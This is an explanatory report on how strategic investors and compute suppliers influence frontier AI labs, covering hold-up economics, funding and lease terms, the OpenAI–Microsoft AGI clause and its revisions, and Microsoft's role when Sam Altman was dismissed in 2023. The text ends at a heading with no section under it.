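# How Strategic Investors and Compute Partners Influence Frontier AI Labs

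## How frontier labs come to depend on investors and compute suppliers

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (part of Google). OpenAI and Anthropic began without their own data centres or chips, and both have grown by taking money and computing power ("compute") from much larger technology companies. Those companies usually have more than one role. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, which describes the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before offering shares to the public.

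A strategic investor is one that is also a lab's supplier, distributor, customer or competitor. A compute partner supplies a lab with chips, data-centre capacity or cloud services under a long contract. Often one company is both. OpenAI and Anthropic have each declared a purpose beyond profit, which may one day require them to delay or withhold a model. Partners that have made no such declaration would bear part of the cost.

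### Where the money and the chips come from

Training a model means running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips to set the model's internal numbers. Serving it means running the finished model for customers, on much the same hardware. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that training a then-current model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, quotes him. The report studies Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

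A lab has to pay for compute before the model earns anything. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill of $2.33 billion was twice its revenue. A year later, revenue had reached $16.3 billion against compute costs of $8.95 billion, of which serving customers took only $2.4 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic links its improving return on compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a growing lab has to commit to chips based on revenue it does not yet have. By November 2026 the company had committed $895.4 billion to data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. That is about nineteen years of revenue at the rate of the second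 quarter of 2026, although revenue was growing so fast that the ratio shows little more than the scale of the commitment.

Even a well-funded young company would have had to wait for computing capacity, because chips have been scarce and data centres need land, permits, power and cooling. One developer told reporters in 2023 that nobody could get AI servers from the large cloud companies without an existing contract or payment in advance. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was also short of AI capacity.

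Cloud companies could supply frontier labs with both capital and computing capacity. According to public figures that FTC staff collected, by early 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The labs spend much of this money on the investors' own cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". Chipmakers later made similar deals. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. AMD, another chipmaker, promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply capacity that Anthropic expected to be worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on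 deals*.

Investment funds and banks, which don't sell chips, also finance frontier labs. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026. By then, it was shorter of chips than of cash. Anthropic told investors that it expects future AI demand to be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

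### The levers

Shares give a partner a claim on the lab's value, and ordinary shares also carry a vote on matters such as electing directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that carries no vote and is held mainly by the company's strategic business partners.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on stated terms, and those terms can put pressure on the borrower. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of these notes to Broadcom, a chip designer, to cover quarterly lease payments. UA.News gives the ordinary interest rate as 9%. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert at 85% of the market price, which would give Broadcom more shares per dollar. Anthropic would face these terms even if its sales were weak because it had held back a model for safety.

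In staged funding, an investor releases money in instalments as the lab meets conditions, so it can stop partway. Google and AMD link part of their funding of Anthropic to its lease obligations or to the start-up of their equipment. A condition about model releases would be much more intrusive than these conditions, which concern hardware.

A take-or-pay commitment obliges the lab to pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters saw. Pausing training therefore saves the lab little money, although the commitment gives the supplier no say over training. By contrast, Anthropic can largely cancel its agreement for capacity from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders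 the Upper Hand* (2026).

A revenue share entitles a partner to a fixed percentage of the lab's sales. This gives the partner a reason to want more sales sooner, but no right to make decisions for the lab.

Exclusivity terms bar a lab from using a partner's rivals or selling through them. OpenAI accepted such a term in 2019, when Microsoft became its only cloud provider. Parity terms are milder. In at least one of the partnerships that FTC staff examined, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. Such a clause would prevent a lab from trying a risky model first on its own customers, where it could watch how they used it.

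Licences let a partner use, modify or sell the lab's models and methods, so stopping work on a technology becomes a less effective way for the lab to withdraw it. Licences can also help a competitor. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

Cloud providers gain power over a lab by reselling its models. According to the analysis in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023, and paid them roughly 16 cents on each dollar of those sales. A reseller can promote its own models instead of the lab's. It often collects customers' payments too, so a dispute could delay the lab's cash.

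Finally, partners can gain influence through board roles and access to information. A director votes on the lab's main decisions. A board observer attends meetings and sees the documents but cannot vote. Contractual information rights entitle a partner to financial or technical reports. A partner that learns early of a planned delay has time to use any other influence it has over the lab.

### The right to decide and the power to make a decision costly

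Some of these forms of influence give formal control, which is the legal right to decide. A shareholder with enough votes can replace directors, and a company with a veto can stop a sale. Bargaining power is the ability to influence someone else's decision by making some choices worse for them. Anthropic's founders will hold a majority of the votes on most matters after the public offering, and no cloud provider can outvote them, but their votes do not secure a supply of chips. Bargaining power rises and falls with the chip market even when no contract changes, whereas formal control changes only when someone amends a document.

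Economists have studied the second kind of power mostly as hold-up, in which one party uses its partner's cost of leaving to extract better terms after the partner has committed. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set out the argument in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), and Oliver Williamson developed it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A buyer can choose among many suppliers before signing, but it comes to depend on one of them once it has built equipment or skills that suit only that supplier. The supplier can then extract up to the difference between what the buyer's investment earns in this relationship and what it would earn in the next best one.

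Frontier labs make this kind of investment. Programmers tailor the software that drives an AI chip to that type of chip, so a lab that switches to another type must rewrite it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and its public code suggests the move was still under way 17 months later.

Suppose a training run is worth 100 to a lab, suppliers generally charge 60, and moving the work elsewhere would cost 25 in rewritten software and lost time. If the lab switches suppliers, it keeps 100 − 60 − 25 = 15, and if it stays and pays a price *p*, it keeps 100 − *p*. Its current supplier can therefore raise the price from 60 to 85 before the lab gains by leaving. In general, the most the supplier can charge is the going price plus the switching cost, or the full value of the run if that is lower.

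Instead of taking its 25 in money, the supplier could ask for exclusivity, a wider licence or an earlier release date. The lab would do better to accept than to leave as long as it loses less than 25 by agreeing. It would therefore give up an extra month of safety testing if it valued that month at 20, but would leave the supplier if it valued the month at 30. Owning shares in the lab reduces the conflict slightly, because a partner with a tenth of the lab loses 2.5 on its stake for every 25 it extracts.

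A long contract at a fixed price of 60 prevents the crude form of hold-up, but not every form. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), by Hart and John Moore, explain why. No contract provides for every event. When something unforeseen happens, the owner of the asset decides what to do with it, and a partner who expects this will invest less in the relationship from the start. A compute contract may fix the price and the number of chips but leave open who gets the next generation first, or what happens when a power connection comes late. Anthropic describes what amounts to hold-up among the risks it has a legal duty to consider, saying that suppliers' compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

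In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik reached a similar conclusion from the sociology of organisations. They argued that an organisation depends on another to the extent that it needs a resource, the other has discretion over that resource, and few alternatives exist. They expected organisations to comply with whoever controls such a resource, but also to try to reduce their need for it. Unlike hold-up calculations, their account allows for managers who drop a plan before anyone objects because they know where their chips come from.

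Anthropic seems to be reducing its need for any single supplier. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company has built software that spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and that it plans to lease capacity in data centres that third parties run for it. In the example above, such software might cut the switching cost from 25 to 10 and the ceiling from 85 to 70. But Anthropic has also taken on about $161.2 billion of largely non-cancellable lease obligations related to Broadcom, so it has partly replaced its dependence on suppliers with dependence on creditors.

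### When the supplier needs the lab

A supplier can also be locked in. Suppose it built its data centre to suit this lab, and the next best tenant would pay only 40. Any price between 40 and 85 then leaves both parties better off than separating, and an even split of the difference gives 62.5, just above the going rate of 60. In a shortage, the next tenant would pay the full 60, so threatening to leave would give the lab no bargaining power.

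Suppliers differ in how much they stand to lose if a lab stops paying for capacity built for it. In documents that FTC staff read, one cloud company reasoned that it had little to lose from building for its AI partner, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Broadcom is much more exposed. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom must cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that the Broadcom chips, which are TPUs, would be harder to lease to somebody else than Nvidia's processors, because fewer customers can use them.

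A partner in Broadcom's position might lose $43 billion if the lab failed, so it has more reason than any ordinary supplier to care whether the lab's revenue arrives on time, and therefore to object to a long delay. The same exposure means it can hardly threaten to cut the lab off.

### Safety governance, and a test for influence

Safety-motivated governance consists of corporate arrangements meant to let a lab put safety or its mission above profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US form of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees must have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of its board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi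 Mowshowitz observes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance in general than one for AI safety. The trust allocates formal control but does not lower the cost of changing suppliers.

Whether partners influence safety therefore has to be judged case by case, by asking what the partner could do, what it did, and whether a safety decision changed. A safety decision is a choice to delay, restrict or withhold a model, to pause training, to spend more on testing, or to refuse a use. Contracts and filings usually show what a partner could do. Its conduct is harder to establish, because threats tend to be private and may work without being spoken. Showing that a partner changed a decision requires evidence of what the lab would have done otherwise, and there may be other explanations for the decision. Mowshowitz reads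 the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow the pace of frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. If Anthropic then declines to pause, fear of competitors explains the choice at least as well as pressure from Google or Amazon. Partners can also make a lab more cautious, since a company that resells a model to its own customers risks its reputation if the model does harm.

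## Microsoft and OpenAI: revenue share, exclusivity and the AGI clause

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019, before Amazon or Google invested in Anthropic, and has at some point included most of the levers described above. It also included the AGI clause, which tied Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology and revenue to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do. Outsiders know the contract mainly from company announcements, Microsoft's filings and leaked documents. The companies rewrote the contract three times between January 2025 and April 2026, and their announcements each time showed roughly what each side gave up.

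### From one cloud to many

In 2019 OpenAI was a small research lab, founded as a non-profit, that had just created a for-profit arm to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in that arm. In return, Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and its Azure service became the only cloud OpenAI could use, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The for-profit arm capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to the non-profit.

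OpenAI said in July 2019 that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product to pay for it would change the lab's focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The later AGI clause developed from the term "pre-AGI".

In 2023 the companies signed a larger agreement, whose text they did not disclose. Microsoft has committed about $13 billion since 2019 and had paid in $11.9 billion of that by June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to US regulators.

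Exclusivity guaranteed Microsoft a large customer but limited OpenAI to the capacity Microsoft could build, and OpenAI came to need more. In January 2025 the companies replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI look elsewhere but gave Microsoft the option of supplying the capacity first. The change became public on the day OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. Microsoft (2025) added that it had "approved" OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. If a lab needs its supplier's approval to train on other machines, the supplier can influence the pace of the lab's research even if it never refuses.

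The rest of the contract stayed in force through 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as its assistant Copilot. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the models, was available only on Azure. Each company paid the other a share of certain revenues.

OpenAI next wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and remove the cap on investors' profits. It negotiated with Microsoft for almost a year, and the two signed a non-binding memorandum before reaching a final agreement on 28 October 2025. In the terms published that day, Microsoft supported the new structure (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, which values OpenAI at $500 billion. Its share had been 32.5% before OpenAI's most recent funding rounds. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation,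 received 26%.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI free to choose its next supplier, but OpenAI also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the models met certain capability criteria. It could also sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud. These permissions show that Microsoft's earlier rights had extended to decisions about where and in what form OpenAI released its models.

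### How the AGI clause worked

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements from 2019 until its removal. The early form of the clause worked in two steps.

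Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could decide that AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board belonged to the non-profit and had to serve OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so it had no duty to protect Microsoft's returns.

Willison says Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would then become void. The 2019 wording suggests a narrower loss, since a licence for pre-AGI technologies would leave Microsoft with the older models but no claim on the new system or its successors. The practical difference may be small, because customers would soon stop paying for the older models.

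The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test for AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI would not have needed to earn that sum first.

This is a poor measure of general intelligence. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still fall short of $100 billion in profit, because rivals with similar systems had driven down prices or because it cost too much to run. A much narrower system that wrote software very well could pass. The test is easy to understand as a financial term, because the threshold equalled the investors' maximum return. Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could expect to pay its early investors in full. It remains unclear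 who would have judged whether OpenAI could generate that profit, or what would have happened if the board had declared AGI before OpenAI met the test.

The October 2025 agreement changed both steps. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would apply or what AGI meant. The same restructuring removed the profit cap that had given the $100 billion figure its meaning, and whether the figure still applies is not public.

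Much less now depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, but those rights would end in 2030 even without that verification.

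The contract's definition of research included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. This matters for safety because a decision by OpenAI that a model was too dangerous to release would not by itself have ended Microsoft's rights to the research behind it. The announcement does not explain what Microsoft could do with such a model, and Microsoft may have had no right to sell one.

### Safety device and bargaining threat

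The clause can be read as a safety device. OpenAI needed a commercial partner to pay for its research, but its founders thought the end product might be too powerful for any company to own. The clause let the non-profit take the partner's money and still keep that product from the partner. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined that, if everything went to plan, the board would pay the investors their capped return, end the relationship, and go back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity.

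The clause had serious gaps as a safety device, though. None of the published wording required OpenAI to pause, test or withhold anything once it had AGI. The clause settled who held the rights to a system but did not stop OpenAI's board from releasing it carelessly. It would also have taken effect very late, when Microsoft already had rights to every earlier model and perhaps to many of the methods that led to the new one. And while OpenAI ran mainly on Azure, it would still have needed Microsoft's data centres after its board ended Microsoft's licence.

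The clause gave OpenAI a bargaining threat that reversed the usual hold-up problem, because the lab could exploit what its supplier had already invested. Suppose Microsoft expected its licence and revenue share to be worth 100 from some date onwards, and that a declaration of AGI had a 30% chance of surviving a challenge in court. The declaration would then cost Microsoft 30 on average, so Microsoft would do better to make any concession worth less than that. If OpenAI gained whatever Microsoft lost, it would gain 30 on average from declaring, before subtracting legal fees, damages and the cost of worse treatment from its main supplier. Microsoft would need to take the threat seriously only if those costs came to less than 30.

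Both revisions of the clause weakened the threat. The profit test pushed the 30% towards zero while $100 billion in profits was out of reach. The panel took away OpenAI's power to choose when the clause took effect, and the licence through 2032 reduced the 100 that Microsoft stood to lose. As far as the public terms show, neither revision added a safety test.

The clause also gave both companies a financial interest in what should have been a technical judgement. OpenAI would gain if AGI was declared early, because it would keep more of its revenue, and Microsoft would gain if it was declared late. Neither interest was related to the system's safety. A board member who cared only about the mission might also have wanted to declare AGI early, to keep a powerful system away from commercial pressure. Microsoft would have had no way to distinguish that motive from the financial one.

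The known facts of the 2025 negotiations fit the bargaining account. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* reported that the consequences of reaching AGI had been a major sticking point. In public, both chief executives played the idea down. In February 2025 Microsoft's Satya Nadella was dismissive of companies that award themselves an AGI milestone, and in August OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted after the October agreement had made billions of dollars depend on the term. OpenAI never announced an AGI declaration under the clause, and the public record does not show whether its negotiators threatened one.

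The purpose of the clause probably changed over time. In 2019 OpenAI had no major product and no prospect of reaching AGI soon, so it could hardly use the clause as a threat, and a sincere concern about ownership is the simplest explanation for it. By 2025 OpenAI had a large business and wanted Microsoft's agreement to a new corporate structure. Microsoft had billions invested in a partner whose board could cut it off and had dismissed Altman in November 2023 without consulting investors. By then the clause was more useful in negotiation than as a protection, because each side could trade it for something it wanted.

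### Amazon's investment and the end of exclusivity

The October agreement had preserved one important form of exclusivity, under which API access to OpenAI's models was available only through Azure until AGI. Amazon, whose cloud business AWS is Azure's main rival, tested the limits of that term four months later.

In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, nearly four times what Microsoft had committed since 2019. In return, OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. AWS would also become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. The journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026) reports these terms in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* and notes that OpenAI had already arranged in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud.

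On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing between them had changed. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, and that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs. A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software has to send everything the model needs each time. An agent that works on a project for days needs a system that remembers what it has already done. The statement left room for Amazon to offer such systems, but any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that came out of the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure, as would Frontier itself.

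Amazon was therefore going to sell a product that ran on its competitor's servers. The arrangement also depended on a technical distinction that engineers could easily blur, because a service with memory usually works by sending many separate requests to a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the next renegotiation began because Microsoft worried that OpenAI's plans with AWS might breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. According to Foley, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

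Microsoft had reasons to settle. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so Amazon's money would make its stake safer. According to the February statement, the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers. If the share was 20%, as the press reports, Microsoft would receive 20 cents of every dollar OpenAI earned through Amazon, even though Microsoft supplied none of the computing. Exclusivity was still valuable because it kept customers on Azure, but suing to defend it would have damaged a company in which Microsoft was a major shareholder.

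### What the amendment of April 2026 changed

The companies announced the new terms on 27 April 2026. The table compares them with those of the previous October.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AGI | Ends Microsoft's exclusivity, research rights and revenue share, once a panel verifies it | None in the announced terms |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
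| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A percentage of revenue until AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
| Sales through other clouds | API products on Azure only | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |

The terms Microsoft announced dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announced licence no longer depends on AGI either.

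Both companies made concessions in the amendment. OpenAI could now sell everywhere, and the amount it would owe Microsoft was capped. Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its Azure sales or risk losing its income from OpenAI because of a decision by OpenAI's board or a panel. The change mattered less to customers than the announcement suggests, because OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. Foley reads the amendment as Microsoft officially approving what was already happening.

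One effect is probably good for safety. OpenAI can now say publicly whether a model has reached AGI without moving billions of dollars between the two companies, so OpenAI researchers who judge a model's abilities have one less reason to expect pressure over the answer.

The loss is harder to measure, because most of the clause's protection had already gone. The original version could have kept Microsoft from using AGI at all. From October 2025 Microsoft held a licence to post-AGI models through 2032, so the April 2026 amendment removed mainly the financial consequences of declaring AGI. The October agreement deserves more of the attention that commentators gave to the April amendment, because it also let another very rich company join the race to AGI. It freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. If Microsoft used OpenAI's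 technology for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, but OpenAI described those limits as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

A non-exclusive licence could also spread the technology more widely. PPC Land explains that OpenAI may now grant other companies rights comparable to Microsoft's without breaching the contract. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights extended to the models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces. If OpenAI gave several partners similar rights, it would find a dangerous model harder to withdraw, because each partner might be entitled to keep running its own copy. The April announcement does not oblige OpenAI to grant such rights, and OpenAI has commercial reasons not to share its weights.

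The requirement to ship first on Azure is a parity term of the milder kind FTC staff described. It does not apply if Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what a product needs. The announcement does not specify whether a small trial with selected testers counts as shipping. If it does, OpenAI would have to involve Microsoft in even the most cautious release. Otherwise, OpenAI can still test a risky model on a small group before Azure customers receive it.

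### What Microsoft earns, and what a delay would cost it

Microsoft's revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026, and $10 billion in the following quarter alone, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The quarterly figure was almost 11% of Microsoft's total revenue for that quarter. Todd Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026), citing the quarterly filing, reported that it was also more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. At that rate, Microsoft would receive $40 billion a year from OpenAI.

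These totals combine cloud services with revenue-share payments, and Microsoft does not separate the two. According to leaked documents reported by TechCrunch, Microsoft received $865.8 million in net revenue share in the first nine months of 2025. Neither company has confirmed the reported rate of 20%. If that rate is right, and if "net" means after subtracting the 20% that Microsoft paid on its own Azure sales of OpenAI's models, then OpenAI's revenue exceeded those sales by about $4.3 billion over the nine months.

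Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have so far affected its accounts more than its cash. Its stake fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, as OpenAI brought in other investors. Microsoft still recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments in fiscal 2026, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Most of the gain came from the recapitalisation, which left Microsoft with a smaller share of a company with a higher book value, so the gain is a poor guide to whether OpenAI is making money.

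Microsoft is also exposed to OpenAI. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion for past business, or about two months' worth at that quarter's rate. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's commitments made up about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Jez Corden, 2026) describes an analysis of the filings that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Cutting OpenAI off during a dispute would badly damage Microsoft's own sales. Microsoft has begun to spread its risk by working with Anthropic, as OpenAI has by turning to Amazon, Google and Oracle.

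None of the announced terms gives Microsoft a right to order or block a release. Its interest in OpenAI's release dates is financial. If OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons and lost $6 billion of sales that year, Microsoft's 20% revenue share would fall by $1.2 billion, before applying the cap. Microsoft would also bear about a quarter of any lasting fall in the value of OpenAI's shares. It would gain in the same proportion if the delay prevented an accident that would have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did.

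The cap changes this calculation, though the companies have not disclosed its size. If the cap were $30 billion, to use an invented figure, and OpenAI paid $10 billion a year, it would reach the cap in three years. If that happened well before the end of 2030, delaying a model would only postpone some of Microsoft's payments. If sales were too low to reach the cap by then, every lost sale would permanently reduce Microsoft's total, because the payments stop after 2030. A low cap therefore gives Microsoft less reason to object to a cautious release, while a high cap leaves its interest in early sales almost as strong as it would be without one.

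## November 2023: Microsoft's leverage when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the night of Tuesday 21 November he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. The board had full legal authority over OpenAI, but several parties used their bargaining power to press it into reversing its decision. One of them was Microsoft, which had no board seat and almost no warning of the dismissal.

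Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims. The outcome does not settle how much influence Microsoft had.

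### The five days

Four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. That evening they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. The next day Murati warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The board publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no details. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director, and he resigned within hours.

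Microsoft at first supported the new leadership, saying in a statement that day that it remained committed "to Mira and the team" and had full access to everything it needed from OpenAI (Microsoft, 2023). By Saturday evening, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman from Monday. Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Toner testified that she thought the merger was worth considering. Sutskever opposed it, and he recalled that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

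On Sunday the directors were still negotiating with Altman about his return, and D'Angelo was trying to find a new board that his colleagues would accept. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes texts in which Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's proposal and that it was time to prepare "plan b". Murati later replied that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". These messages show that Nadella was already bargaining with a director before Microsoft made any public offer. The board instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft.

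Within days, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, had signed a letter threatening to quit and follow them. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. On Monday morning Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign. On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. That night OpenAI announced his return under a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

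### Whether the dismissal was a safety decision

The directors dismissed Altman because, they said, they could no longer supervise him. They were not trying to delay or withhold a particular model, so this was not a safety decision in the narrow sense. Toner testified about a pattern of deceit and resistance to the board's oversight. She and McCauley learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's November 2022 release, as Toner had already said in an interview covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Altman responds that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

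Some of the complaints concerned safety directly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. The directors also cited a test of GPT-4 conducted without the committee's approval. McCauley testified that she doubted the non-profit was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever, who had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, said that Altman's conduct made it harder to create safe AGI, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto, 2026).

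Others deny that safety was the issue. Murati, who supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, said her own concerns were "completely management related". She complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes.

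The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a part-time board learns about risks mainly from the chief executive. It therefore has a safety reason to remove one it does not trust, even if it has no objection to any current model. Very little suggests that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous system. The nearest thing to evidence is a text in which Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", and that was her paraphrase during a crisis. The dismissal matters for safety mainly because a board that cannot remove a chief executive permanently would also struggle to impose a pause that he opposed.

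### What Microsoft could offer or withhold

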